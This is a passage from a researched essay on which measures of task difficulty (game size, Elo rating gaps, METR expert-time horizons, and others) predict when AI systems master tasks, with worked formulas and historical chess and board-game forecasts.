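# Which measures of task difficulty predict when AI will master a task

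## What a difficulty measure must do

People who forecast AI progress often use a number to represent how hard a task is, such as the count of positions a board game allows or the hours a job takes a professional, and compare it with what AI systems could do in earlier years. Such a number is a difficulty measure. An AI system masters a task when it reaches a stated standard on it, and the first time any system does so is a milestone, recorded with its date. Milestones run from the checkers programs of the 1950s to the mathematical proofs of 2026, so there is a long record for checking these forecasts.

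A difficulty measure must estimate how hard a task is for machines, which can be very different from how hard it is for people. A pocket calculator multiplies ten-digit numbers instantly, but for decades no program could reliably tell a cat from a dog in a photograph, which a small child does easily. Difficulty measures are usually built from facts about people or about the task itself, so their estimates for machines can be wrong.

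### From a number to a date

Predicting when AI will master a task requires a difficulty value for the task and a trend in AI ability on the same scale. The forecast is the date when the trend reaches the task's value. Suppose engineers rate flat-pack furniture by the number of assembly steps and define mastery as success half the time. Suppose also that the best robot could assemble half of the 20-step pieces it attempted in January 2024, half of the 40-step pieces in January 2025, and half of the 80-step pieces in January 2026. If the number of steps keeps doubling every year, the forecast for a 640-step wardrobe is January 2029.

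The same sum as a formula:

date = t₀ + d × log₂(D ÷ C)

Here t₀ is the date of the latest measurement, C is the difficulty AI could handle then, D is the difficulty of the target task and d is the doubling time. The logarithm is the number of doublings still to come. For the wardrobe, 640 ÷ 80 is 8, which is three doublings, so the date is 2026 plus three years, or 2029.

The formula also shows how mistakes affect the forecast. If the engineers miscounted and the wardrobe really has 1,280 steps, the forecast slips by one doubling, to January 2030. Undercounting by half would cause the same one-year delay for a target at any distance. If the number of steps the robots can handle starts doubling every eight months instead, they master the wardrobe in January 2028, a year early, and the error grows with distance. For a piece eight doublings away, it would be two years and eight months.

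A forecast described in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) went wrong in this second way in early 2026. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, rates software tasks by the time an expert needs for them. In January, Cotra started from Claude Opus 4.5, which succeeded about half the time on five-hour tasks. The past pace, a little under two doublings a year, implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She allowed for some acceleration and forecast 24 hours, with 15 and 40 as her 20th and 80th percentiles. METR then estimated about 12 hours for the next model, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. By early March, Cotra was guessing more than 100 hours by the end of the year. The 12-hour estimate was uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long.

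The trend in models' scores can be reliable even when the scores themselves are uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, including the uncertainty in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic timing error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the models' scores by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about 1.2 doublings in the formula. This would change a predicted date unless the same error affects the target task's timing, in which case the two cancel.

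### Order and timing

A forecaster can be right about which task AI will master first and wrong about the year, or the reverse. Suppose someone in 2023 had used an earlier part of the robot trend to forecast when robots would master five pieces of furniture. The last two columns show two possible outcomes.

| Piece | Steps | Forecast | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stool | 20 | 2024 | 2029 | 2024 |
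| Glass cabinet | 40 | 2025 | 2030 | 2028 |
| Bookcase | 80 | 2026 | 2031 | 2026 |
| Desk | 160 | 2027 | 2032 | 2027 |
| Wardrobe | 640 | 2029 | 2034 | 2029 |

In outcome A, the measure predicts the order of the tasks correctly, but every date is off by five years. In outcome B, it predicts four dates exactly but wrongly places the cabinet before the desk. AI masters the cabinet later because glass can break, and a count of steps doesn't include that risk.

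Rank correlation measures how closely two orders agree. Each piece gets one rank by steps and another by date of mastery, and d is the difference between the two. Spearman's version is 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of pieces. It gives 1 when the two orders match, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. Outcome A scores 1. In outcome B the cabinet moves two places and the bookcase and the desk move one place each, so Σd² is 6 and the score is 1 − 36 ÷ 120, or 0.7.

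A rank correlation of 0.7 on five items is weaker evidence than it looks. Five items can be ordered in 120 ways, and 14 of those score at least 0.7, so chance alone would produce such a score about one time in nine. Rank correlation also ignores dates, so timing needs a separate test, such as the average error, which is five years for outcome A and 0.6 years for outcome B.

### Choosing the standard

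Neither test can be applied until someone defines mastery. In *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, José Hernández-Orallo (2015) observes that the difficulty of Pac-Man depends on how many points one wants to score. He also gives an example from animal psychology, in which the task is to choose whichever of two panels has fewer dots. He wrote a program that cannot count, but samples random points on each panel and picks the panel where fewer of them land on black. It is right about 87% of the time with 100 points per panel, 85% with 50, 75% with 10, and 57.5% with one. Many animal studies accept 80% as success, which the program achieves with 50 points, but it would fail a 95% standard even with 100.

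In checkers, the date of mastery varies by half a century depending on the standard chosen. Arthur Samuel's program could beat novices by 1956, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), and in 1962 it apparently beat Robert Nealey, a player of uncertain strength who won the Connecticut title four years later. In *Checkers is solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) describe their program, Chinook, which narrowly lost a title match to the world champion, Marion Tinsley, in 1992. Tinsley withdrew from the 1994 rematch through illness after six draws, so Chinook took the title without winning a match against him. By 1996 it was much stronger than any human player. In 2007 the team proved that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, and produced a strategy that never loses.

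AI mastered checkers in 1962 if the standard is beating an amateur, in 1994 if it is winning the world title, in 1996 if it is outplaying every human, and in 2007 if it is playing perfectly. AI Impacts points out that even perfect play can be improved on, since a strategy that never loses may still let weak opponents escape with a draw. In chess, machines took about 49 years to cross the human range, from a beginner's level to the best human's, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). A forecast that names the game but not the standard can therefore be off by decades even if its calculations are correct.

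### Four requirements

To be useful for forecasting, a difficulty measure must meet four conditions. Forecasters must be able to measure a task's difficulty before AI succeeds at it. People must be able to interpret the measure. Its trend must hold steady. And it must capture most of what makes tasks hard for AI, so that AI masters tasks with the same score at about the same time.

Measuring difficulty in advance is nearly trivial for the rules of a board game, but for long pieces of work somebody has to find skilled people and time them. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical study of METR's data, note that METR had no valid timing for 29% of its 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. The problem grows as models get stronger. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who work at METR, reported in November in *AI R&D-relevant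 model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities they track are getting harder to measure.

A difficulty measure should be easy to interpret because most of the tasks a forecaster cares about have never been measured, so their difficulty has to be guessed. Almost anyone can guess whether a job takes an hour or a month, but nobody can guess its rating on an abstract scale. Nguyen and Fithian contrast METR's approach with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which pools many tests into one score. That score isn't tied to any outside quantity, which lets the index combine very different tests but makes the score harder to interpret.

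A difficulty measure must also produce a steady trend. This is the one requirement nobody can check in advance, because a forecast depends on the trend continuing. The doubling time Cotra relied on changed within weeks. The relationship between expert time and difficulty can also change. On METR's present tasks, difficulty for AI rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of expert time, but Nguyen and Fithian see no a priori reason why longer tasks should follow the same line.

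The last requirement is the hardest to meet. The price of a freelance programming job is easy to record and understand, but it is a poor guide to how hard the job is for AI. The glass cabinet failed in the same way. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* (2026) looked for what expert time leaves out. It used an AI model to mark METR's longer tasks on about 25 features, such as whether the solver can easily check its own score or needs a new idea, and then tested whether any feature explained where four recent models did better or worse than expert time predicted. Almost none did. This is only weak support for expert time, because the uncertainty on each result was wide and all the tasks were software work that a computer can grade. A feature that hardly varies within those tasks cannot explain much there, even if it matters a lot in other work.

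### The circularity problem

One tempting shortcut is to let the AI systems themselves show how hard a task is. Examiners do this with pupils: a question that only the best pupils answer is a hard one. The statistical version, item response theory, gives each AI model an ability θ and each task a difficulty b, and sets the chance of success at

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a says how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has an even chance.

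This works well on tasks that some models pass and others fail. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) estimated difficulty only from AI models' successes and failures, then compared it with the time people need. On METR's tasks, the estimated difficulty accounted for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time, and tasks one unit more difficult took people about 2.26 times as long. This relationship let them estimate human times for tasks that nobody had timed.

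Difficulty inferred from AI results shows only that a task no AI has yet done is too hard today, and those are the tasks a forecaster most wants to know about. Suppose the best model has ability 3, and a is 1. It has a 0.7% chance of success on a task of difficulty 8 and less than one chance in 20,000 on a task of difficulty 13. Ten attempts at either task will very likely all fail, so the results will look the same. Yet if ability rises by one unit a year, one task is five years away and the other ten. Liu and colleagues ran into this problem with Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and kept only the challenges that at least one model had solved because the difficulty estimates for the rest were unreliable.

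The number therefore has to come from somewhere else, and in principle one could calculate it. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) describes a letter test that rates each series by the simplest program that generates it, adding the program's length in bits to the logarithm of the number of steps it runs. The series a, d, g, j, whose next letter is m, rates 9. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x, whose next letter is g, rates 12 because it interleaves two series that run in opposite directions. Although the ratings were calculated without any test-taker's scores, people did worse on series with higher ratings.

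For a letter series, though, the task and its solution are the same thing. For other tasks they differ, and Hernández-Orallo warns that a very complex environment can have a very simple winning strategy. Rating contract drafting this way would require the shortest program that drafts contracts acceptably, but the forecast would then be unnecessary because a program could already do the task.

### Five stand-ins

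Forecasters have made serious use of five rougher measures. The number of positions in a game can mean its state-space size, which counts the legal positions the game can reach, or its game-tree size, which counts the positions one must search to determine the result from the start. The rating gap is the difference in Elo rating between the best program and the best human. Elo ratings measure playing strength, and the difference between two players' ratings gives the expected score between them. Learning time is how long a person must practise to become good at a task. Expert time is how long a person who already has the skill takes to complete one instance of the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses this measure. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system.

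## The number of positions in a game

The size of a game is the easiest of the five measures to calculate in advance. The usual definitions come from Victor Allis's thesis, *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence* (1994). State-space size is the number of legal positions. Game-tree size is the number of positions reached at the end of a search that follows every move and reply until it determines the result.

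### Counting noughts and crosses

Noughts and crosses has few enough positions to count. Each of the nine squares holds a cross, a nought or nothing, which gives 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements. Crosses move first, so the board must hold either equal numbers of crosses and noughts or one extra cross, which leaves 6,046. Removing the arrangements in which play continued after someone made a line of three gives a state-space size of 5,478. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, reduces this to 765 by treating rotations and reflections as the same position.

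Allis estimates the size of the tic-tac-toe game tree as 9! = 362,880, because the first player has nine squares to choose from, the second has eight, and so on. This is too high because play stops when someone completes a line, and the true number of games is 255,168. The tree is much bigger than the state space because players can reach the same position in different orders. For example, they can fill a drawn board, which has five crosses and four noughts, in 5! × 4! = 2,880 ways.

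Nobody can count chess this way, so researchers estimate the size of its game tree by raising the average number of legal moves to the power of the average length of a game. Chess has about 35 legal moves in a typical position and lasts about 80 moves, counting each side's separately, and 35⁸⁰ is about 10¹²³. Go has about 250 legal moves and lasts about 150, which gives 10³⁶⁰. State-space estimates are also rough. Allis put checkers at 10¹⁸, while *An Upper Bound on the Complexity of Tablut* (2021) lists it at 5 × 10²⁰ and gives both 10⁴³ and 10⁵⁰ for chess. The famous games differ so much in size that such errors rarely change their order.

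### Solving a game and beating people at it

A game's size bears most directly on solving it, which means working out what happens under perfect play. Allis distinguishes three degrees of solving. A game is ultra-weakly solved if someone has proved the result of perfect play from the starting position, even if nobody knows the moves. Hex is an example. It cannot end in a draw, and an extra piece never hurts a player. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any move and then follow that strategy, so the first player must have a winning strategy, though the proof doesn't show what it is.

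A weak solution adds a strategy that secures the result from the start of the game. A strong solution gives the best play from every legal position, including positions that arise only after blunders. Allis also requires the strategy to run on a good computer within a few minutes per move. Without that condition, chess would already count as weakly solved, since a search of the whole game tree would find such a strategy given unlimited time.

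Programs usually play a game better than any human before the game is solved. Logistello beat the world Othello champion 6–0 in 1997, but the result of perfect play was unknown until *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) proved that it is a draw. A weak solution doesn't even guarantee good play. If the first player can always win, a program that knows the winning strategy may still play badly when it moves second.

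### Sizes and dates

The table gives both sizes as powers of ten, so 21 means 10²¹. Most of the board-game sizes come from *Two-Player Perfect Information Games* (Hsu, 2022), a lecture that follows the field's main survey, *Games solved: Now and in the future* (van den Herik, Uiterwijk and van Rijswijck, 2002). For Go, the table uses the later count of legal positions, 2 × 10¹⁷⁰, instead of the survey's 10¹⁷², which includes illegal positions.

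| Game | State-space size | Game-tree size | Mastery | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 21 | 31 | 1994 | Won the world title |
| Othello | 28 | 58 | 1997 | Beat the world champion |
| Chess | 46 | 123 | 1997 | Beat the world champion |
| Shogi | 71 | 226 | 2012 | Beat a retired former champion |
| Go | 170 | 360 | 2016 | Beat a leading professional |
| Go-Moku | 105 | 70 | 1992 | Weakly solved |
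| Renju | 105 | 70 | 2000 | Weakly solved |
| Backgammon | 19 | 144 | 1993 | Level with a former champion |
| Poker (two-player limit hold'em) | 14 | 17 | 2015 | Nearly perfect play |

Go-Moku is five-in-a-row on a 15 × 15 board, and Renju is a variant that forbids the first player some moves.

Backgammon has about 2 × 10¹⁹ positions, counting the ways to place each side's fifteen pieces on the 24 points, on the bar or off the board. The estimate of its game tree assumes 21 different dice rolls, about 20 legal plays for each, and 55 turns. The date given for backgammon is that of TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's program, which according to Allis lost to a former world champion by 40 points to 39.

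The rules of limit hold'em fix the size of the bets. *Solution Methods for Two Player Games* (Müller, 2023) counts about 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points, each defined by the two private cards, the shared cards and the betting that one player can see. Including the opponent's hidden cards gives roughly a thousand times as many positions. By 2015 a team at the University of Alberta had a strategy so close to perfect that a lifetime of play could not reliably distinguish it from a perfect one.

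Checkers, Othello, chess, shogi and Go are in order of increasing size by either measure. AI mastered them in that order, except that it mastered both Othello and chess in 1997. If tied games share the average of their ranks, the squared rank differences sum to 0.5 and the rank correlation is 1 − 3 ÷ 120, or 0.975. The correlation falls when other games are included.

| Games ranked | By state-space size | By game-tree size |
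|---|---|---|
| The five classic board games | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| With Go-Moku and Renju | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| With backgammon and limit poker as well | 0.21 | 0.21 |

These figures depend on the standards used. The shogi date is based on wins in 2011 and 2012 over a 68-year-old who had held the Meijin title in 1993. No program beat a reigning Meijin until 2017, a year after programs mastered Go. Using that date makes the score for the classic games 0.875. Replacing limit hold'em with no-limit matters much more, raising the state-space score for all nine games from 0.21 to 0.66. In no-limit, players choose how much to bet, which raises the count to about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, and programs beat leading professionals at the two-player version in 2017.

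The number of positions predicts the timing poorly even for the classic games. Chess has 10²⁵ times as many positions as checkers, or 83 doublings, and AI mastered it three years later, which is one doubling every 13 days. At that rate, the formula from the previous section predicts mastery of shogi in 2000, twelve years too early, and of Go in 2012, four years too early. Using game-tree size instead, it predicts 2000 for shogi and 2005 for Go. Nothing in computing doubles every 13 days, so the calculation doesn't reflect a real trend. AI mastered Othello and chess in the same year even though chess has 10¹⁸ times as many positions.

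### Why a large game can be easy

In all five classic games, both players see the whole board, there are no dice, and a position usually changes slowly. Until Go, programmers also approached them in much the same way, with programs that searched some moves ahead and evaluated the resulting positions. In games like these, a bigger game tree generally means that a program can search a smaller share of the possible continuations. The added games break this pattern for different reasons.

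Pruning means skipping parts of the tree that cannot affect the result. Suppose a player has found that move A leads to a draw, and then finds that move B allows a reply that beats her. She can drop B without looking at the other replies, because a competent opponent would choose the winning one. Alpha-beta search works this way. If it looks at the best moves first, it examines only about the square root of the number of positions in the tree, which reduces Othello's 10⁵⁸ to 10²⁹. Takizawa's proof, which also relied on a strong program to choose which positions to prove, searched about 10¹⁸ positions.

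Halving every exponent would not change the ranking, but pruning saves far more in some games. A Go-Moku player who makes four in a row threatens to win on the next turn, so the opponent has to block and can consider only one or two of more than a hundred legal replies. Allis's program looked for chains of such threats that end in a win. Its complete winning strategy for the first player contains 138,790 positions, out of a state space of 10¹⁰⁵, and no line of play in it is longer than 35 moves. Researchers used similar knowledge to solve Connect Four and Qubic, a 4 × 4 × 4 version of noughts and crosses. *Compressed Game Solving* (2024) names nine men's morris, solved in 1993, as the first non-trivial game that researchers solved without relying much on such knowledge.

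Good evaluation of positions matters even more for programs that only need to win. Such a program searches some number of moves ahead, then estimates which side is winning. Around 1994 the strongest chess program, Deep Thought, searched about ten moves ahead. With 35 choices per move, that makes 3 × 10¹⁵ lines of play, which ideal pruning cuts to about 35⁵, or 50 million. The other 70 moves of the game account for most of chess's 10¹²³ possible lines of play, but the search doesn't reach them.

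Backgammon has a larger game tree than chess, but AI reached the top level in backgammon four years sooner. Counting the pieces is a fair guide to who is ahead in chess, while backgammon has no such simple guide. Dice also make pruning harder. *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025) explains that the value of a position in a game of chance is an average over random outcomes, so alpha-beta search no longer works. TD-Gammon still reached the top level while looking only three moves ahead, because it had learned to judge positions from 1.5 million games against itself.

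Poker is an exception in the other direction, a small game that took a long time to master. When cards are hidden, perfect play means choosing among moves with the right probabilities, because an opponent can exploit a player who never bluffs or always does. The best way to play one hand also depends on how the player would have played the others, so a program can't solve each position separately. The Alberta team had to adjust the whole strategy 1,579 times, which took 900 core-years of computing.

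AI did not master Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identity of their pieces, until 2026. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) reports that a program called Ataraxos beat the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer 15–1, with four draws. Stratego's game tree, at about 10⁵³⁵, is larger than Go's, which is consistent with AI mastering it later. But Ataraxos won by using a neural network to guess the hidden pieces and searching only the plausible arrangements.

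Finally, a game can have a structure that makes its size irrelevant. In Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The way to win is to write the heap sizes in binary and count the 1s in each column. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5:

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 2 | 1 | 2 |

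The player to move should make every column even. Only the twos column is odd, so she takes two counters from the heap of 3, which leaves 1, 4 and 5. Any move by her opponent changes one heap, which makes at least one column odd again. For example, if he takes the whole heap of 5, she cuts the 4 to 1, he takes one of the two remaining counters, and she takes the last. She can always make every column even again, and an empty table has only even columns, so only she can empty it.

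The same rule works at any scale. Nim with 57 heaps of 999 counters has 1,000⁵⁷ = 10¹⁷¹ positions, more than Go. The first player can win by removing one whole heap, which leaves 56 equal heaps and so makes every column even. Anyone with a pencil and enough time can then play the rest of the game perfectly.

### What size says about solving

Van den Herik and colleagues concluded that game-tree size matters more than state-space size in determining whether researchers can solve a game. Go-Moku fits this well, since researchers have solved it but not chess, even though its state space is 10⁵⁹ times as large as that of chess. Its game tree is 10⁵³ times smaller. Game-tree size also fits Go-Moku and Renju better in the correlations above. They added that brute force suits games with small state spaces, while expert knowledge suits games with small trees. They also found that games tend to be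 easier to solve when the first player has a bigger advantage, because the attacker can keep making threats.

Heule and Rothkrantz dispute this picture in *Solving games*. Researchers solved Qubic in 1980 but awari, an African game of sowing seeds, only in 2002, although awari is smaller by both measures. Across the eight solved games they list, the rank correlation between size and the year they give for the solution is −0.15 for state-space size and 0.10 for game-tree size. This doesn't refute the survey, which also compared solved games with unsolved ones, but it does show that neither size is much help in predicting which solvable game will be solved first.

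Heule and Rothkrantz prefer a third number, the count of positions for which the finished solution has to store a move. Qubic needs 2,929 and awari 8.89 × 10¹¹. For the six games with a known solution size, the correlation with date is 0.77. But a forecaster can't measure solution size until somebody has solved the game, or at least knows which shortcuts will work.

State-space size predicts dates well in one case, when researchers solve a game by listing every position, working backwards from finished games. The work then grows in step with the number of positions. Researchers listed 7.7 × 10⁹ positions for nine men's morris in 1993 and 8.9 × 10¹¹ for awari in 2002, which is one doubling every 1.3 years. Pentago, a two-player game of lining up marbles, has 3 × 10¹⁵, or 11.7 doublings more. At that rate it would have been solved in 2017, and Müller dates the solution to 2014. If the average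 pace from 1993 to 2014 continued, a full list for checkers would arrive in the mid-2030s and one for chess around 2130.

### The predictions of 1990

In 1990 Allis, Jaap van den Herik and Bob Herschberg predicted how strong programs would be in 2000 at each game played at the Computer Olympiad, a tournament for game programs. Allis's thesis reprints these predictions, and Hsu's version adds Go on a 9 × 9 board. "Above champion" meant clearly stronger than the best human, and "champion level" meant about equal.

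| Game | Prediction for 2000 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Solved | Solved in 1988 |
| Qubic | Solved | Solved in 1980 |
| Go-Moku | Solved | Solved in 1992 |
| Nine men's morris | Solved | Solved in 1993 |
| Awari | Solved | Solved in 2002 |
| Checkers | Above champion | Stronger than any human by 1996 |
| Othello | Above champion | Champion beaten 6–0 in 1997 |
| Renju | Above champion | Solved in 2000, without the professional opening rules |
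| Scrabble | Above champion | Near or at champion level in 1994 |
| Backgammon | Above champion | Near champion level in 1993 |
| Chess | Champion level | Champion beaten in 1997 |
| Draughts (10 × 10) | Champion level | Around 40th in the world in 1994 |
| Chinese chess | Grandmaster | High professional level in 2007 |
| Go (9 × 9) | Grandmaster | Not reached |
| Bridge | Grandmaster | Not reached |
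| Go (19 × 19) | Amateur | Amateur |

The Connect Four forecast was safe because Allis had helped to solve the game, and Qubic had been solved ten years earlier, though the three men didn't know it. The record is still good. The forecasts for Go-Moku, nine men's morris, checkers, Othello, chess and full-size Go all came true, and the one for awari was off by two years. The forecasts for bridge and small-board Go clearly failed, and both were too optimistic. By 1994 Allis already thought the bridge forecast had been a mistake.

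The forecasters who made this list combined size with what they knew about each game, and much of the list depended on that knowledge. Size alone would have put Go-Moku, with 10¹⁰⁵ positions, well behind chess. Allis expected to solve Go-Moku because experienced players knew that the first player had an overwhelming advantage. Chinese chess is about as large as chess, and he attributed its lag to programmers having put less effort into it.

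In 2000 researchers made a second set of predictions, for 2010. They expected programs to have solved awari, checkers and Othello. Checkers was solved in 2007, but Othello was not solved until 2023. They again predicted grandmaster-level bridge, ten years after the first attempt, and correctly predicted amateur-level play in full-size Go. Yen, Chen and colleagues reasoned more directly from the size of the game. In the ICGA Journal (2004), they noted that Chinese chess lies between chess and Go in complexity, and expected it to be the next chess-like game in which a program beat a top human, before 2010. By 2007 programs were playing at the level of a seventh-dan professional, two grades below the highest.

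### The argument from Go's size

Go was the standard example of a game too big for computers. People argued that programs play well by searching ahead, and that the work of searching grows with the game tree. Go's tree is 10²³⁷ times the size of chess's, and chess had already pushed the fastest computers to their limits, so they concluded that no foreseeable computer would play Go well.

As it stands, the argument would also have put chess out of reach. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so no computer could search either a tree of 10¹²³ or one of 10³⁶⁰ in full.

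A better version of this measure counts only the positions a program actually searches, not the whole game tree. With ideal pruning, looking ten moves ahead requires searching about 35⁵ positions in chess and 250⁵ in Go, which is some 18,600 times as many, or 14 doublings. If computing speed doubles every 18 months, Go programs would match the chess programs of 1997 about 21 years later, in 2018, which is only two years from the actual date.

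Searching as deeply in Go as in chess would not have been enough, because a program must still judge the positions it reaches, and nobody knew how to write down that judgement for Go. Counting stones is a poor guide to who is winning. Allis wrote in 1994 that a beginner who had played a few hundred games could beat the best programs, because people learn which shapes of stones are good. Deep search could partly make up for a lack of this knowledge in chess and checkers, but not in Go.

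Go on a 9 × 9 board separates the two explanations. It has at most 3⁸¹ positions, about 4 × 10³⁸, which is fewer than chess has. Even if every empty point were a legal move for 45 moves, the game tree would have only about 10⁷⁹ positions. If size were the obstacle, programs should have mastered this game before chess. The forecasters of 1990 hoped programs would play it at grandmaster level by 2000. That didn't happen, although a machine had beaten the world chess champion in 1997.

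Progress came from better judgement. From about 2004, programs began to evaluate a position by playing many semi-random games from it to the end and counting the wins, a method called Monte Carlo search. AlphaGo, the program that Google DeepMind entered against Lee Sedol in March 2016, added neural networks that had learned to suggest moves and to estimate who was ahead. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, describes it as a combination of fairly standard pieces, most of them familiar to the students in her course. Go's tree was as large in 2016 as it had been in 1994, when its programs were still at novice level. (The dated forecasts for Go belong with the ratings of its programs, in the next section.)

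### Tasks without positions

Allis called games micro worlds, in which a small set of rules determines every possible state and common sense plays no part. Very little paid work is like that. Nobody can list the legal positions in a negotiation, a nursing shift or a boiler repair, because no set of rules defines which moves exist or when the job is over. State-space size and game-tree size therefore can't be calculated for most tasks that forecasters care about.

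For tasks that aren't games, counting the possible outputs doesn't help much in predicting when AI will master them. A 43-word note drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10¹⁷² possible wordings, more than the number of positions in Go. Most of these wordings are gibberish, and a language model writes a sensible one in a second or two.

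## Rating gaps between machines and people

The gap in Elo rating between the best program and the best human shows how close programs are to winning a game, because it shrinks as programs improve, while the number of positions in the game stays the same.

### The Elo formula

Arpad Elo designed his system to rate chess players from their results against each other. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If a player's rating is x points above her opponent's, the share of the points she should expect is

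expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−x ÷ 400))

| Rating gap x | 10^(−x ÷ 400) | Expected score | Points from ten games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 0.562 | 0.64 | 6.4 |
| 200 | 0.316 | 0.76 | 7.6 |
| 400 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 9.1 |

A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. Predictions depend only on the difference between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating would not change any prediction. Two ratings can therefore be compared only if the players have met each other or share opponents.

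After a set of games, a chess player's new rating is the old one plus K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a number chosen by the chess authorities. If K is 20 and a player scores 8 points from ten games when her expected score was 6.4, she gains 20 × (8 − 6.4) = 32 rating points.

The formula can also convert a score into a rating gap. If a player scores a share s of the points, the implied gap is 400 × log₁₀(s ÷ (1 − s)). In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish chess master, bet that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978, when the program Chess 4.7 scored 1.5 points out of 6 against him. That 25% score implies a rating 191 points below Levy's, which was about 2380, so the program played at roughly 2190.

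### From a gap to a date

Dividing the gap by the programs' yearly gain gives the number of years left:

date = t₀ + (H − M) ÷ g

Dividing the gap between the best human's rating and the best program's by the number of points programs gain per year gives an estimate of how many years programs need to catch up. Around 1988 the strongest chess machine, Deep Thought, had a rating of about 2550, and the world champion, Garry Kasparov, was near 2800. At 50 points a year, the 250-point gap would close in 1993. Deep Thought's successor, IBM's Deep Blue, beat Kasparov in 1997.

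This formula needs no logarithm, unlike the one for the robots and the furniture, because a rating is already a logarithm of the odds. Ed Felten makes the same point in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*. Exponentiating every rating would turn chess's straight line into an exponential curve without changing the predicted results.

At a gain of 50 points a year, a 100-point error in a rating moves the forecast by two years, and ratings of machines have often been that uncertain. In *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, the computer scientist and chess master Regan puts the number of serious games between people and machines over 40 years only in the low hundreds, so he estimated ratings from the quality of the moves. His estimate for Deep Blue in 1997 was 2850, plus or minus 190, a margin of nearly four years of progress either way.

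### Forecasts for chess

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in a 1957 talk that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016). Simon had no ratings to work from, but AI Impacts later put the first complete chess program, from 1957, at about 800, a beginner's rating, though it doubts the data. From that level, Simon's forecast would have required programs to gain 200 points a year to reach 2800 by 1967.

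The actual pace was much slower. In 1967 Mac Hack Six became the first program to enter a human tournament. It scored half a point from five games, which gave it a rating of 1243, according to *Computer chess* (van den Herik, 2018). That is an average gain of 44 points a year from a rating of 800 in 1957. The table repeats the calculation for later programs, with the same starting point and a target of 2800.

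| Year | Program | Rating | Gain per year | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Mac Hack Six | 1243 | 44 | 2002 |
| 1978 | Chess 4.7 | about 2190 | 66 | 1987 |
| 1983 | Belle | about 2200 | 54 | 1994 |
| 1988 | Deep Thought | about 2550 | 56 | 1992 |

These forecasts range from ten years early to five years late, compared with the 1997 match. The least accurate one takes the program's rating from a six-game match. The ratings also mix American and international lists, which don't quite agree. Even so, a forecaster in 1967 could have come within five years of a milestone 30 years away, much closer than Simon came. The rate of improvement also stayed fairly steady afterwards. Felten gives a historical average of about 50 points a year, although Regan's estimates flatten in later years.

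Experts' guesses varied more. *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), an internet discussion among chess programmers, includes figures from a book by Levy and Monty Newborn. At the 1989 computer chess championship, 43 computer scientists and strong players were asked when a program would beat the world champion. The table compares some of their answers with other forecasts.

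| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Error against 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | 1957 | By 1967 | 30 years early |
| Levy, extending a graph of ratings | 1986 | 1994 | 3 years early |
| Feng-hsiung Hsu, designer of Deep Thought | 1989 | 1994 | 3 years early |
| Larry Kaufman, chess programmer | 1989 | 1995 | 2 years early |
| Median of the 43 | 1989 | About 2000 | 3 years late |
| Robert Hyatt, author of Cray Blitz | 1989 | 2000 | 3 years late |
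| Mean of the 43, leaving out "never" | 1989 | 2005 | 8 years late |
| Levy, as one of the 43 | 1989 | 2014 | 17 years late |
| Hyatt, revised | 1993 | 2010–2020 | 13 to 23 years late |

Levy recalls his extrapolation differently in HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play*, where he says he wrote an article naming 1997 as the first year a program would beat a reigning champion in a match. If so, that prediction was exactly right, but his later guess, in 1989, was 17 years too late.

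Hyatt's revision shows that knowing a problem well can mislead. He had spent years on the isolated passed pawn, which sometimes wins the game and is sometimes lost. His program couldn't search far enough ahead to tell which would happen, and he concluded that the solution was further off than he had thought. His example was sound, but ratings had kept rising despite weaknesses in earlier programs that also looked fundamental.

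Other specialists changed their minds just as quickly. In *ComputerChess History*, Marsland and Schaeffer (1990) thought that defeating Kasparov might take a few more years. A year later, in the panel paper *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991), Schaeffer expected conventional programs to fall short for a long time, and Marsland allowed 25 years for a match defeat.

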